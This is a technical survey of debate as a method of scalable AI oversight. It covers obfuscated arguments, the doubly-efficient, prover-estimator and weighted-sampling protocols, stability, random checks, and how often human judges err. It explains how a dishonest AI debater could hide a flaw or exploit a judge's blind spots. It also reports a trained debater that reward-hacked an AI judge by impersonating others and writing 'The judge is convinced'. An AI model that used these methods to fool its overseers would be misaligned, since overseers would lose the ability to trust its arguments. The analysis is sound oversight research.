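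*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) extends the example to many intervals. The dishonest debater splits the numbers below x into intervals and claims that each one contains no prime factor of x. At most two of these claims are false, because x has only two prime factors. If the intervals stop at the square root of x, exactly one claim is false, because only the smaller factor is in that range.

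Suppose there are N intervals, and the factor is equally likely to lie in any of them. Each claim is then correct with probability 1 − 1/N, but the conclusion is certainly false. Checking m claims at random finds the false one with probability m/N. With a million intervals, 100 checks find it 0.01% of the time, and a 90% chance of finding it requires 900,000 checks.

When exactly one of a million steps is false, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being that step, the union bound correctly puts the chance of an error somewhere in the argument at 100%. Treating the steps as independent would wrongly give the argument a 37% chance of being sound. A judge who is 99.9999% sure of each step has therefore learned almost nothing about a conclusion that depends on all of them.

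Barnes and Christiano also give a construction that needs only logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". The first assertion is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. The debater can then defend any assertion P by picking a new statement B and asserting "B implies P" and "if B implies P, then P". Both are true if P is true. If P is false, exactly one is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false.

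Each level doubles the number of assertions without adding another false one, so after 20 levels only one of about a million assertions is false. An opponent who cannot tell whether A, B and the rest are true has to guess at every level, and reaches the error with probability 1/2²⁰. The original theorem relies on the same path to the error, but here nobody can tell which branch to follow.

### Why honest and dishonest arguments look alike

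Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in debates between people, who argued over physics problems before judges recruited online. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would be hard for them. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they were studying. They had not measured this, or systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

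Honest arguments could be just as long and fragile. Two trees for honest answers had around 30 questions each with less than half the tree filled in. At the bottom of these trees, the debaters' largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater there, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Even 99% confidence in each step would not be enough, because if a full tree has 60 steps, the union bound allows up to a 60% chance of at least one error.

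Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks a flaw is unlikely, and another who thinks there is probably one somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct even if it is dishonest. An honest debater facing a dishonest argument can only object that some step must be wrong, and a dishonest debater can make the same objection to an honest argument.

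Barnes and Christiano did not expect factoring itself to defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and so give little weight to the opponent's failure to find one. The physics arguments had no such obvious sign that a flaw would be hard to find. An expert may sense from long practice that an approach is suspicious but have no way to justify that to a layperson within the debate.

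Changing how the judge scores the debaters helps only a little. If the judge just picks a winner, a debater who says a step is 99.99% likely to be true wins 98% of the time against one who correctly says 98%. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities on average. But if a step is false only once in N times, the average reward for admitting this doubt shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, so detecting that reward takes on the order of N debates.

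They concluded that overseers can trust only arguments in which a random search would find any flaw. Such arguments are either short enough to search or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps fail. If the debaters are limited to polynomial computing time, the guarantee falls from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems with a polynomial-length proof that a randomised checker can verify.

### Writing the whole argument out

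*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a debate that works within that limit. It represents human judgement as an oracle, which an algorithm can query but not look inside. In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out all T steps of the computation, including every predicted human judgement. Bob names one step that is wrong. The judge checks that step by reading the entries it depends on and querying the oracle at most once.

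If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong given the entries it depends on, by the same reasoning as in Aksu's proof for trees. Bob can find such a step by running the computation and comparing the results, which takes about as long as Alice's work. The debate is therefore complete, meaning that an honest party with a correct claim can win, and sound, meaning that a dishonest party with a false claim cannot, even if the dishonest party has unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does about as much work as solving the problem requires, while the judge does much less.

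The drawback is the length of the transcript. An AI system may solve a problem in 1,000 steps that no person could judge, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a person could. The full transcript then has a million steps. A debate in two stages needs only 2,000 if Bob can tell which step is false. Alice writes out the short version, Bob picks the false step, and Alice expands only that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that if neither debater can tell which of the 1,000 steps is false, Bob has to check the expansion of every one, which again takes a million steps.

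The same article suggests that Bob could test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the factoring example, Bob would multiply two known primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether a given interval contains a factor of the product. A false "no" would show that Alice was bluffing. For the test to work, Bob must know the answers, and Alice must be unable to distinguish the test questions from the real ones. For some cryptographic puzzles, producing even one question with a known answer is too hard, so the method does not work in general.

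### When the oracle is noisy

People disagree about many questions, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers each query "yes" with some fixed probability, independently each time. In their example, an AI system reviews the literature on caffeine and learning and must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, Alice states the probability that a human rater would see such a flaw, say 75%. If Bob disputes the figure, the judge asks many raters and compares the result with Alice's figure.

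Randomness gives a dishonest debater another way to cheat, a problem Irving and colleagues left unsolved in 2018. Alice could choose outcomes that are each plausible but together lead to a very improbable result. The 2023 protocol prevents this by having the debaters draw every outcome jointly. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the fractional part of the sum, which is random if either number is, decides the outcome.

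Alice could still misstate many probabilities slightly, and over T steps the effects could add up. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz. Write P(O) for the probability that the computation accepts a given input when it uses the oracle O. The condition is that, for every other oracle O′ and every input,

|P(O) − P(O′)| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between the two oracles in the probability of a "yes" to any one query.

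K measures how much the computation magnifies errors in the answers. If the computation picks one question at random from a list and returns its answer, K is about 1. For a majority vote over a long list of questions, each 90% likely to get a "yes", K is about 2.5, because the chance must fall from 90% to 50% before the result flips. If the conclusion needs a "yes" to all T questions, and raters are nearly unanimous on each, K is about T. The number of judge queries grows with K², so the protocol saves no queries when the conclusion depends on every step being right.

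The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up. If every stated probability is within 1/d of the truth, the chance of acceptance shifts by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. For a disputed step, the judge draws 192d² log 100 samples, where log is the natural logarithm, and rejects Alice's figure if it differs from the sample average by 1/(4d) or more. With K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. The number of samples is

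192 × 150² × log 100 ≈ 19.9 million.

The judge would thus need about 20 million independent human answers to a single question.

These constants come from an error budget in the proof. The original computation accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, and under the theorem the debate accepts it with probability at most 2/5. The proof divides the difference of 1/15 into 1/150 for misstated probabilities that Bob lets pass, 1/25 for wrong verdicts about disputed steps, and 1/50 for Bob's own sampling errors. The last item is a union bound over T steps, with 1/(50T) for each.

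Most of the 19.9 million samples are needed only to keep the proof simple. The theorem states only that the number of queries grows at most in proportion to K², and a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised in the proof checker Lean uses different constants. The factor of 192 comes from a loose form of the Chernoff bound. Using Hoeffding's inequality instead would reduce the factor to 32 and the number of samples to about 3.3 million. Also allotting misstated probabilities half of the 1/15, instead of a tenth, would lower d to 30 and the number of samples to about 150,000. The square would remain in a tighter proof, because halving the tolerance or doubling K quadruples the number of samples needed unless raters are close to unanimous.

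The theorem guarantees the right result only 60% of the time. A majority vote over about 130 debates would reduce the error to 1%, but only for noise that is independent from one debate to the next. If most people answer some kind of question wrongly, their answer counts as correct in the model, because the oracle's probabilities define what is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong on some queries. A dishonest Bob could exploit such queries even in the simplest version of the protocol. If the judge is wrong on 0.1% of questions, a correct transcript of 10,000 steps contains about ten that the judge would reject, and Bob needs to find only one.

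### How few queries can decide a debate

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect, or query, across the input and the transcript to decide correctly. For an n-bit input, every problem that debate can decide efficiently can be decided with a number of queries proportional to log n. Any function that depends on all its input bits needs at least log₂ n queries.

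The upper bound again relies on a complete transcript. Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, a network of simple logical operations that computes the function. Bob writes the address of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads log s bits for the address and three more for the gate's output and two inputs, a total of log s + 3 queries. A circuit with a million gates needs 23 queries, and one with a trillion needs 43. The paper's figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input therefore fits circuits that are not much larger than the input.

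The result assumes that the judge reads every queried bit correctly and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Another theorem covers judges who choose at random which bits to read. It allows for errors caused by this random choice, but not for misread bits.

A single wrong answer can reverse the outcome. Suppose Alice's claim is false and only one gate in the transcript is wrong. If the judge misreads one bit of the address, they check a different gate, find it correct, and accept the claim. Misreading the gate's output or inputs can have the same effect. An error on any query can therefore cause a miss. With 23 queries and a 1% error rate on each, the chance of a miss could be as high as 23%, or 21% if the errors are independent. The bound for false alarms is only 3%, because when every gate is correct, it doesn't matter which one the judge checks, and only errors in the last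 three reads can cause a rejection.

In a debate between language models, reading the address might mean finding line 4,812 of a transcript, which the judge could easily double-check. The final step is harder to protect because it may require human judgement. The paper lists human-judgement oracles and debaters with limited computing power among its open problems.

### Checking without an opponent

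All of these protocols need an honest opponent who can find the flaw. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that overseers can count on one, and replace the opponent with random checks. Suppose a result stays the same whenever at most 1% of the oracle's answers are wrong. A false result then requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, and 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer, however long the argument is.

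Debate needs extra safeguards when later questions depend on earlier answers, because a dishonest system could misreport which questions came up. In a protocol by Chen and colleagues, the system must commit to its record with checksums before the judge chooses what to inspect. The protocol holds even against a system with unlimited computing power, but the number of checks grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels of dependence between questions.

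Random checks lose their advantage when the result depends on every answer, as in the factoring argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that needs the support of a majority of 99 papers and has exactly 50 in its favour. A single wrong paper among those 50 would overturn the claim, so Bob would have to check them all.

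## Proofs about debate that limit the weight of any single step

A code reviewer may be sure that a long function contains a bug without knowing where it is. In the debate protocols described so far, an opponent in that position can't use what it knows, because it has to name a false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the opponent states probabilities instead. A dishonest debater then gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it, but an honest debater needs an argument that does not hinge on a few of its steps.

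### Probabilities in place of an accusation

The prover, Alice, defends an answer, and the estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities. The debate runs as follows.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then gives yes with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
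3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true, which may depend on the outcomes already drawn for earlier subclaims. Random draws settle the subclaims provisionally, and an agreed rule combines them into a provisional verdict on the current claim. If Bob's new figures imply a different probability for the claim from his old one, Alice on average gains the difference if she called the direction correctly and loses it if she did not. The stake for the round multiplies the amount.
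4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with a higher stake.
5. At the bottom level, a human judge decides whether the subclaim is true. Alice's reward there depends in the same way on the gap between Bob's figure and the judge's answer.

Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's total reward. Suppose Alice's claim is true, but Bob puts its probability at 20% and Alice says that is too low. She offers three true subclaims, any two of which would establish the claim. If Bob assigns each subclaim 100%, the claim must also have a probability of 100%, and Alice collects 80% of the stake. To stay consistent with 20%, Bob must assign each subclaim about 29%. Alice then earns nothing on average in that round, but Bob's probabilities for three true subclaims are far too low. If Alice disputes one of them and the judge finds the subclaim true, she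 collects 71% of a much larger stake.

The stakes grow by a factor of 8/ε per round, where ε is the largest error in Bob's probabilities that an argument must tolerate. With ε = 10%, each round's stake is 80 times the previous one, so Alice can lose at most 1/79, or about 1.3%, of the current stake in all earlier rounds combined. In the round where Bob's error is exposed, an honest Alice expects to gain at least 5% of the stake. Bob therefore cannot profit by lying early and telling the truth later.

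### Stability

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with 10,000 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 0.01% chance of being false. Because his probabilities can depend on earlier draws, they can also reflect that exactly one subclaim is false, and so still imply that the conclusion is false. Whichever subclaim Alice disputes is almost certainly true, and Bob's probability for it is off by about 0.01 percentage points on average. Even at 80 times the stake, Alice gains less than 1% of what the previous round was worth.

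A dishonest Bob can use the same figures against an honest argument. Suppose all 10,000 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one. Bob can claim that exactly one is false and that each has a 0.01% chance of being false. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion, but his probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.01 percentage points, so Alice again has little to gain from disputing any one of them.

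Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude this case with a condition called stability. In the form their theorems use, a decomposition is stable if it meets the following condition:

*If each of Bob's probabilities is within ε of the correct value, whatever the outcomes of the earlier subclaims, then the probability they imply for the conclusion is within ε/2 of the correct value.*

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives an example with ε = 10%. If Bob believes each true subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the conclusion with at least 95%, so the error must shrink at each step up the tree. A conclusion that needs two subclaims fails this test because the error grows, with 90% for each implying only 81% for both. A conclusion that needs a majority of three subclaims passes, with 97.2%. One that needs two such majorities fails, with 94.5%, but passes with 98.3%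 if each majority is taken over five subclaims.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let n be the length of the question in bits, and suppose that a full argument which people could check would take about nᶜ steps, for some fixed c. The theorems concern decompositions whose depth grows in proportion to log n. The completeness theorem states:

*Suppose the decomposition is stable on all but a fraction γ of questions, and Alice is able to answer every subclaim correctly on all but a fraction γ. Then there is an honest strategy for Alice that, on all but a fraction 2γ of questions, earns at least (1 − ε)/n on average against any Bob.*

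The 2γ is a union bound over the two conditions that a question can fail. The soundness theorem has neither condition:

*For every strategy of Alice's and every η > 0, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most P(Alice's answer is correct)/n + η, with computing power that exceeds hers by a bounded factor.*

So stability matters for usefulness but not for safety. If an argument is unstable, Bob can still stop a dishonest Alice from profiting, but he may also defeat an honest one. In the error budget, instability produces false alarms, while the soundness theorem limits misses whether or not the argument is stable.

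The two theorems together determine what training should produce. Suppose Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can, a situation known as a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. The equilibrium theorem states:

*If the decomposition is stable on at least a fraction 1 − ε/(4n) of questions, and Alice is able to answer all its subclaims on at least the same fraction, then at every such equilibrium Alice's answer is correct with probability above 1 − 4ε.*

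Alice earns a reward of about (1 − ε)/n if she is honest, and at most about (1 − w)/n if she answers a fraction w of questions wrongly. If w were larger than ε, she would do better to switch to honesty. Approximations in the proof, including an allowance for a slightly inexact equilibrium, add another 2.5ε to this bound on w, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues round the total up to 4ε.

A guarantee of 99% therefore requires ε = 0.25%, and the stakes then grow 3,200-fold per round. Bob's computing power is a greater obstacle. The bound on it contains the factor 2²ᑫ, because the proof represents his probabilities for every combination of answers to the q subclaims. The theorem also requires q to be on the order of (8/ε)ᶜ. With ε = 10% and c = 2, that is about 6,400 subclaims, and 2²ᑫ has more than 3,800 digits. This factor counts as a constant in the theory because it does not grow with n, but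 no computer could carry out a construction that large.

The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly adjusting his probabilities until Alice can no longer tell them from the truth. Each adjustment requires the correct answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that Alice always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her.

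Bob must also have access to whatever Alice knows. In the comments on his article with Brown-Cohen, Irving wrote that if Alice is a much stronger or very different model, she may make arguments that she can navigate and Bob cannot. The 1 − 4ε figure is also an average over questions, so Alice could be wrong every time on one kind of question if that kind is rare enough in training.

### Barnes's reservation

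In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's article, Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work but called the paper's title "a bit misleading". Barnes thought the result should not much change opinions on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for oversight by decomposition. Barnes argued that overseers could always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty, in this view, was telling the honest ones from the dishonest ones, which the protocol does not do for the examples in the original 2020 article. Barnes read the definition of stability as ruling out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct.

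Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, who was also in the discussion, thought the result should still be significant news to most people who knew about the problem, because it shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness. This helps an error budget, since a protocol that wrongly rejects some honest arguments is safer than one that accepts dishonest ones. But a protocol that rejects most honest arguments is of little use, so its usefulness depends largely on how often a stable argument exists.

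Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, debaters may usually be able to find a compact, stable argument for what they know, and the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a future protocol might identify cases where the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one, and accept long, fragile arguments in those cases.

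### Stability from independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an argument stable if enough independent evidence is available. Their construction adapts von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits. At each level of the tree, it makes several copies of everything below, gives each copy fresh evidence, and takes a majority vote. With v votes per level, every human judgement in the original argument needs

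s = vᵈ

pieces of supporting evidence, where d is the depth. For ε = 1% and c = 2, the proof's formula gives v ≈ 20 if the unspecified constant in the number of subclaims is one. A single human judgement then needs 20 pieces of evidence at depth one, 400 at depth two and 8,000 at depth three.

Each piece of evidence must give the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε/(4n), whatever the other pieces indicate. Less reliable evidence, for example evidence that is right two thirds of the time, is enough if s grows by a further factor of about log(n/ε). But its reliability must still hold whatever the other pieces indicate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no queries to the judge can verify this, so someone has to know from another source how the evidence arose.

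Safety now depends on this knowledge. The soundness theorem still holds, but it applies to the claim the debaters argue about, which is now a claim about what most of the evidence supports. If the pieces of evidence fail together, most of them can support a false conclusion, and Alice can win by truthfully reporting what they support.

A forum note of August 2026, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, gives a simple case. Suppose that with probability e all the evidence rests on the same flawed source and is wrong, and that otherwise all of it is right. Each piece is then wrong with probability e, as it could be if the pieces were independent. But the pieces are all wrong together, so the majority is also wrong with probability e, however many votes there are. With e = 1%, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, whereas a majority of five independent pieces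 would be wrong 0.001% of the time. Votes at higher levels do not help either if their copies draw on the same source.

The note describes this blind spot as the worst case for a given error rate and pairwise correlation, but a cause that misleads only half of the evidence does more damage. For a very large body of evidence with pairwise correlation r, the share of wrong pieces varies from question to question with mean e and variance V = re(1 − e). Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, then gives

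P(at least half are wrong) ≤ V / (V + (½ − e)²).

With e = 1% and r = 0.01, the limit is 0.041%. The evidence reaches this limit if exactly half the pieces are wrong on 0.041% of questions and the remaining errors are spread evenly over the other questions. A cause that misleads every piece would produce the same correlation by affecting only 0.010% of questions, so it is about four times less harmful. If the correlation is unknown, the only limit is the one that applies to any majority vote, 2e, which is 2% here.

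Checking pieces of evidence one at a time cannot reveal a shared flaw, because their individual error rates look normal, but checking pairs against known answers can. Among 10,000 test questions with e = 1%, the first piece is wrong on about 100. A second, independent piece would also be wrong on about one of those, while a piece with the same blind spot would be wrong on all 100. The test works only if its questions trigger the flaw, and Alice chooses the evidence in the real debate. The note suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same prover and distrusting the vote if Cantelli's limit is too high, though a patient prover could build up a clean record first.

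### Sampling subclaims by weight

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol in October 2026 for the same class of arguments. Alice breaks her claim into q subclaims and states an answer to each. These answers must imply her claim, or she loses. If Bob then shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, Alice also loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next round, so he does not need to know which subclaims are false.

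The protocol measures sensitivity with the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, a number from the theory of query complexity. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every sensitive set has a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That smallest sum is ρ. He then picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

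If the conclusion needs all q subclaims, a single error reverses it, so each subclaim needs a weight of 1 and ρ = q. If the conclusion follows a majority and two thirds of the subclaims support it, at least a sixth of all the subclaims must be wrong to reverse it. A weight of 6/q on each supporting subclaim is enough, and there are 2q/3 of them, so ρ = 4. In general, the fewer errors it takes to change the result, the higher ρ is.

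Li and colleagues prove the following:

*If Alice's answer is false and ρ is the largest sensitivity the protocol permits, then each run catches her with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.*

To see why, suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false, and let W be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. Correcting all the answers in W would reverse her conclusion, so W is a sensitive set and its weight is at least 1. Since the total weight is at most ρ, Bob picks a subclaim from W with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice's answer to that subclaim is false, so the same reasoning applies at the next level. After d levels, the judge faces a false answer with probability at least (1/ρ)ᵈ. If Alice breaks a rule along the way, she loses sooner. Like the adaptive union bound, the proof does not require independence between levels.

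A tree with 99 subclaims under every claim and a depth of three has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom. With ρ = 4, each run uses one human judgement and catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64. The chance that a false answer survives k runs is at most (63/64)ᵏ, which falls below 1% at k = 293, so a judge can settle a question with 293 judgements instead of almost a million.

That saving depends on how decisive the evidence is. The table shows how many runs are needed for a 99% chance of catching a lie in the same tree, if every claim in the tree has the same level of support.

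| How the conclusion depends on 99 subclaims | Wrong answers needed to reverse it | ρ | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 99 in favour | 50 | 1.98 | 34 |
| Majority, 66 in favour | 17 | 3.88 | 268 |
| Majority, 60 in favour | 11 | 5.45 | 746 |
| Majority, 55 in favour | 6 | 9.17 | 3,545 |
| Majority, 50 in favour | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 must hold | 1 | 99 | about 4.5 million |

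In the last row, it would be cheaper to check all 970,299 questions once than to sample at random.

The new protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, and they hold for every question, not just on average. Following the protocol honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the earlier protocol Bob's strategy has to fit Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. An honest Alice still has to find a decomposition with low ρ and be able to answer every subclaim in it.

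No protocol can do much better with the same tree if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. Li and colleagues prove that if ρ is at least some value at every node, and all the bottom-level questions are different, then a checker needs on the order of ρᵈ questions. However a checker spreads m questions over the bottom level, some sensitive set receives at most m/ρᵈ of them on average. Reversing all the judge's answers to that set would change the right conclusion, but the checker would notice only if they asked a question in the set. By the union bound, the chance of this is at most m/ρᵈ. To be right 99% of the time with both the original and the reversed answers, the checker needs at least 0.98ρᵈ questions. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 63, so 293 runs are within a factor of five of the minimum. The limit applies even if Bob is honest and helps the judge.

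### When the judge makes mistakes

The proof treats the judge's answers as correct by definition. Suppose the judge instead errs on 1% of questions, independently. An honest Alice then survives all 293 runs with probability 0.99²⁹³, or about 5%. In the other 95% of cases, the judge wrongly rejects at least one true answer, so a single rejection cannot decide the verdict. The chance of a false alarm accumulates across runs, so a 1% error rate per question exceeds the error budget many times over.

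If the errors are independent, the remedy takes little extra work. Whenever the judge rejects an answer, four more judges look at the same question, and the catch counts only if at least three of the five reject the answer. A false catch then occurs in about six runs per million, which gives a probability of 0.18% over the whole debate. Because the first judge also accepts 1% of false answers, the number of runs rises from 293 to 296. The extra judges review only about three answers in an honest debate.

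Asking again does not help if the judge's errors are systematic. Suppose that every judge gets the same 1% of the questions at the bottom wrong, and that neither debater can steer towards those questions. The verdict must then depend on how many runs end in rejection. The judge rejects an honest Alice's answer in 1% of runs and a dishonest Alice's in at least 2.5%. If there are 1,600 runs and Alice loses when 27 or more end in rejection, the chance of a wrong verdict is below 1% whether or not she is honest.

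This takes over five times as many runs as with a perfect judge, and the gap widens with depth. Each level divides the signal by four but leaves the judge's errors at 1%, so the number of runs grows roughly with ρ²ᵈ instead of ρᵈ. At depth six, about 19,000 runs are enough with a perfect judge, while counting rejections takes about 3.8 million. The rule also requires knowing the judge's error rate to within a fraction of the signal, and the signal at depth six is only 0.024 percentage points. A dishonest Alice would also try to place her false claims where the judge is likely to accept them.

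### Robust computations and unstable ones

Stability also makes it possible to check a result without an opponent, as in the random checks that Chen and colleagues proposed in July 2026. They call a result robust if it tolerates a small fraction of wrong answers. This covers cases where a wrong answer changes which questions come next, because only errors introduced directly count towards the fraction.

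In the tree with 66 of 99 subclaims in favour at every level, a false conclusion requires at least 17 wrong answers under each wrong claim, and so at least 17³ = 4,913 wrong answers at the bottom, or 0.51% of the total. Checking about 908 randomly chosen answers gives a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. Debate needs only 268 runs for the same chance, because Bob concentrates on the subclaims that support the conclusion, while random checks are spread evenly over all the answers. Li and colleagues note that uniform sampling is a special case of their weights.

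The larger burden is on the system that has to prove its answer. In a debate, Alice expands only one path through the tree in each run, whereas in the protocols of Chen and colleagues the prover must do the entire computation and commit to all 970,299 answers. One version replaces the checksums with a hash tree, a cryptographic fingerprint that lets the prover reveal single entries later but not change them. In this version, the number of checks doesn't grow with the levels of dependence between questions, but the guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power.

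If the judge is wrong on 1% of questions, 908 checks of an honest record will produce about nine false rejections. That error rate is also about twice the 0.51% of wrong answers that could reverse the conclusion. The majorities would outvote scattered errors, but systematic errors that fell under the same claims could make even an honest computation reach the wrong result.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that there is no general shortcut with a single prover for computations that are not robust. Their result concerns computations that query a random oracle, whose answers are like coin flips, so knowing some reveals nothing about the rest. No proof system can verify every such computation of t steps with a number of queries that grows more slowly than t. This holds even if the prover and the checker exchange many messages,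 and even if the system only has to withstand cheaters with limited computing power.

For example, suppose a computation queries an oracle a million times and outputs whether the number of yes answers is even. Changing one answer reverses the result, but 1,000 random checks would find the change only 0.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues show that one query is enough if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at almost every point, so checking a random point will almost always expose a false record. Nobody has shown that human judgement has a similar structure.

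## Assumed and measured error rates of human judges

All of these protocols end with a person answering a question, and most of the proofs treat that answer as correct by definition. An error budget requires an estimate of how often the person is wrong, and on which questions.

### Errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, replaces the perfect judge with one who makes a limited number of systematic errors. Let μ be a probability distribution over questions. The assumption is:

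*The judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ, and nobody knows which ones.*

To cope with these errors, Irving lets Bob, who challenges Alice's claim, choose a set of questions whose total probability under μ is at most ε. Whenever the judge answers one of these questions, Bob may overwrite the answer. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

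The rule prevents misses because Bob can correct every answer the judge gets wrong, so a false claim can't depend on the judge's errors. But it causes more false alarms, because Bob can also use his allowance to make correct answers wrong. By the union bound, the judge's errors and Bob's changes together affect at most a fraction 2ε of questions, so a true claim is certain to survive if its argument tolerates that many wrong answers.

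In the earlier tree of 970,299 bottom-level questions, 66 of the 99 subclaims under each claim support it. Reversing the conclusion requires at least 4,913 wrong answers, or 0.51% of the total. If μ gives these questions equal weight and covers no others, and the judge answers them all correctly, an honest Alice wins when ε is 0.5% and loses when it is 1%. If the conclusion requires every subclaim to be true, she loses as soon as Bob may overwrite a single answer.

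### Ordinary questions and debate questions

A judge's error rate ε means little without the distribution μ of questions it applies to. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, the questions people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions trained debaters put to the judge. A judge who errs on 1% of ordinary questions will err on every question in a debate if the debaters ask only questions from that 1%.

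Overseers can always learn the induced distribution of questions by watching trained debaters, though they may not know the natural one. But they can know which questions come up without knowing how often the judge answers them correctly.

Training can also make the questions harder for the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes runs in which a debater learned from an AI judge's verdicts, and those verdicts tracked the truth less closely as training went on. Without an opponent, the debater learned to impersonate others and to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced". An error rate measured before such training would have understated the judge's error rate by the end.

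The same can happen without any intent to deceive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't, so the remaining errors are concentrated where human review is weakest.

Irving also sketches how to enforce Bob's limit. Nobody could list all the questions Bob wants to overwrite, so the protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The protocol queries Cliff on whether to overwrite a given question and resets him to the saved state after each answer, which keeps the choices consistent. The overseers check Cliff on random questions from μ to confirm that the overwriting stays within ε. However, Cliff must have worked out in advance which questions will matter, a requirement Irving did not know how to remove.

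### How anyone could know ε

In the comments, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that more expert teams with more time can sometimes give better answers, which would provide "some purchase on ε" if μ is known. On a yes-or-no question, whenever the judge is wrong, either the team disagrees or the team is wrong too. By the union bound, the judge's error rate is therefore at most the rate of disagreement plus the team's error rate. If a team disagrees with the judge on 2% of questions and errs on 1%, then ε is at most 3%. The team's error rate has to be estimated separately, and errors that the team shares with the judge will not show up as disagreement.

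Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly, though Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing". This method gives the largest error rate that developers can guard against while the system still makes progress, which may be smaller than the judge's actual error rate.

Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's changes. Dai's analogy replaces the judge with an oracle that can tell whether any program eventually stops. If the debate is about one program and μ covers all programs, the answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the total, and Bob can overwrite them all. The tree above has the same problem if μ covers a billion equally likely questions. Its 970,299 questions are then less than 0.1% of the total, so with ε = 1% Bob can overwrite the whole tree. An honest Alice would be safe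 only if ε were below about 0.0005%. Irving's reply did not address this objection.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a model of error that distinguishes pressures on a judge that cause mostly random mistakes from those, such as manipulation, that cause predictable ones.

### When judges defer to the model

Experiments avoid the problem of unknown answers by giving non-experts questions that experts have already settled. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and suggested that the improvement may have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

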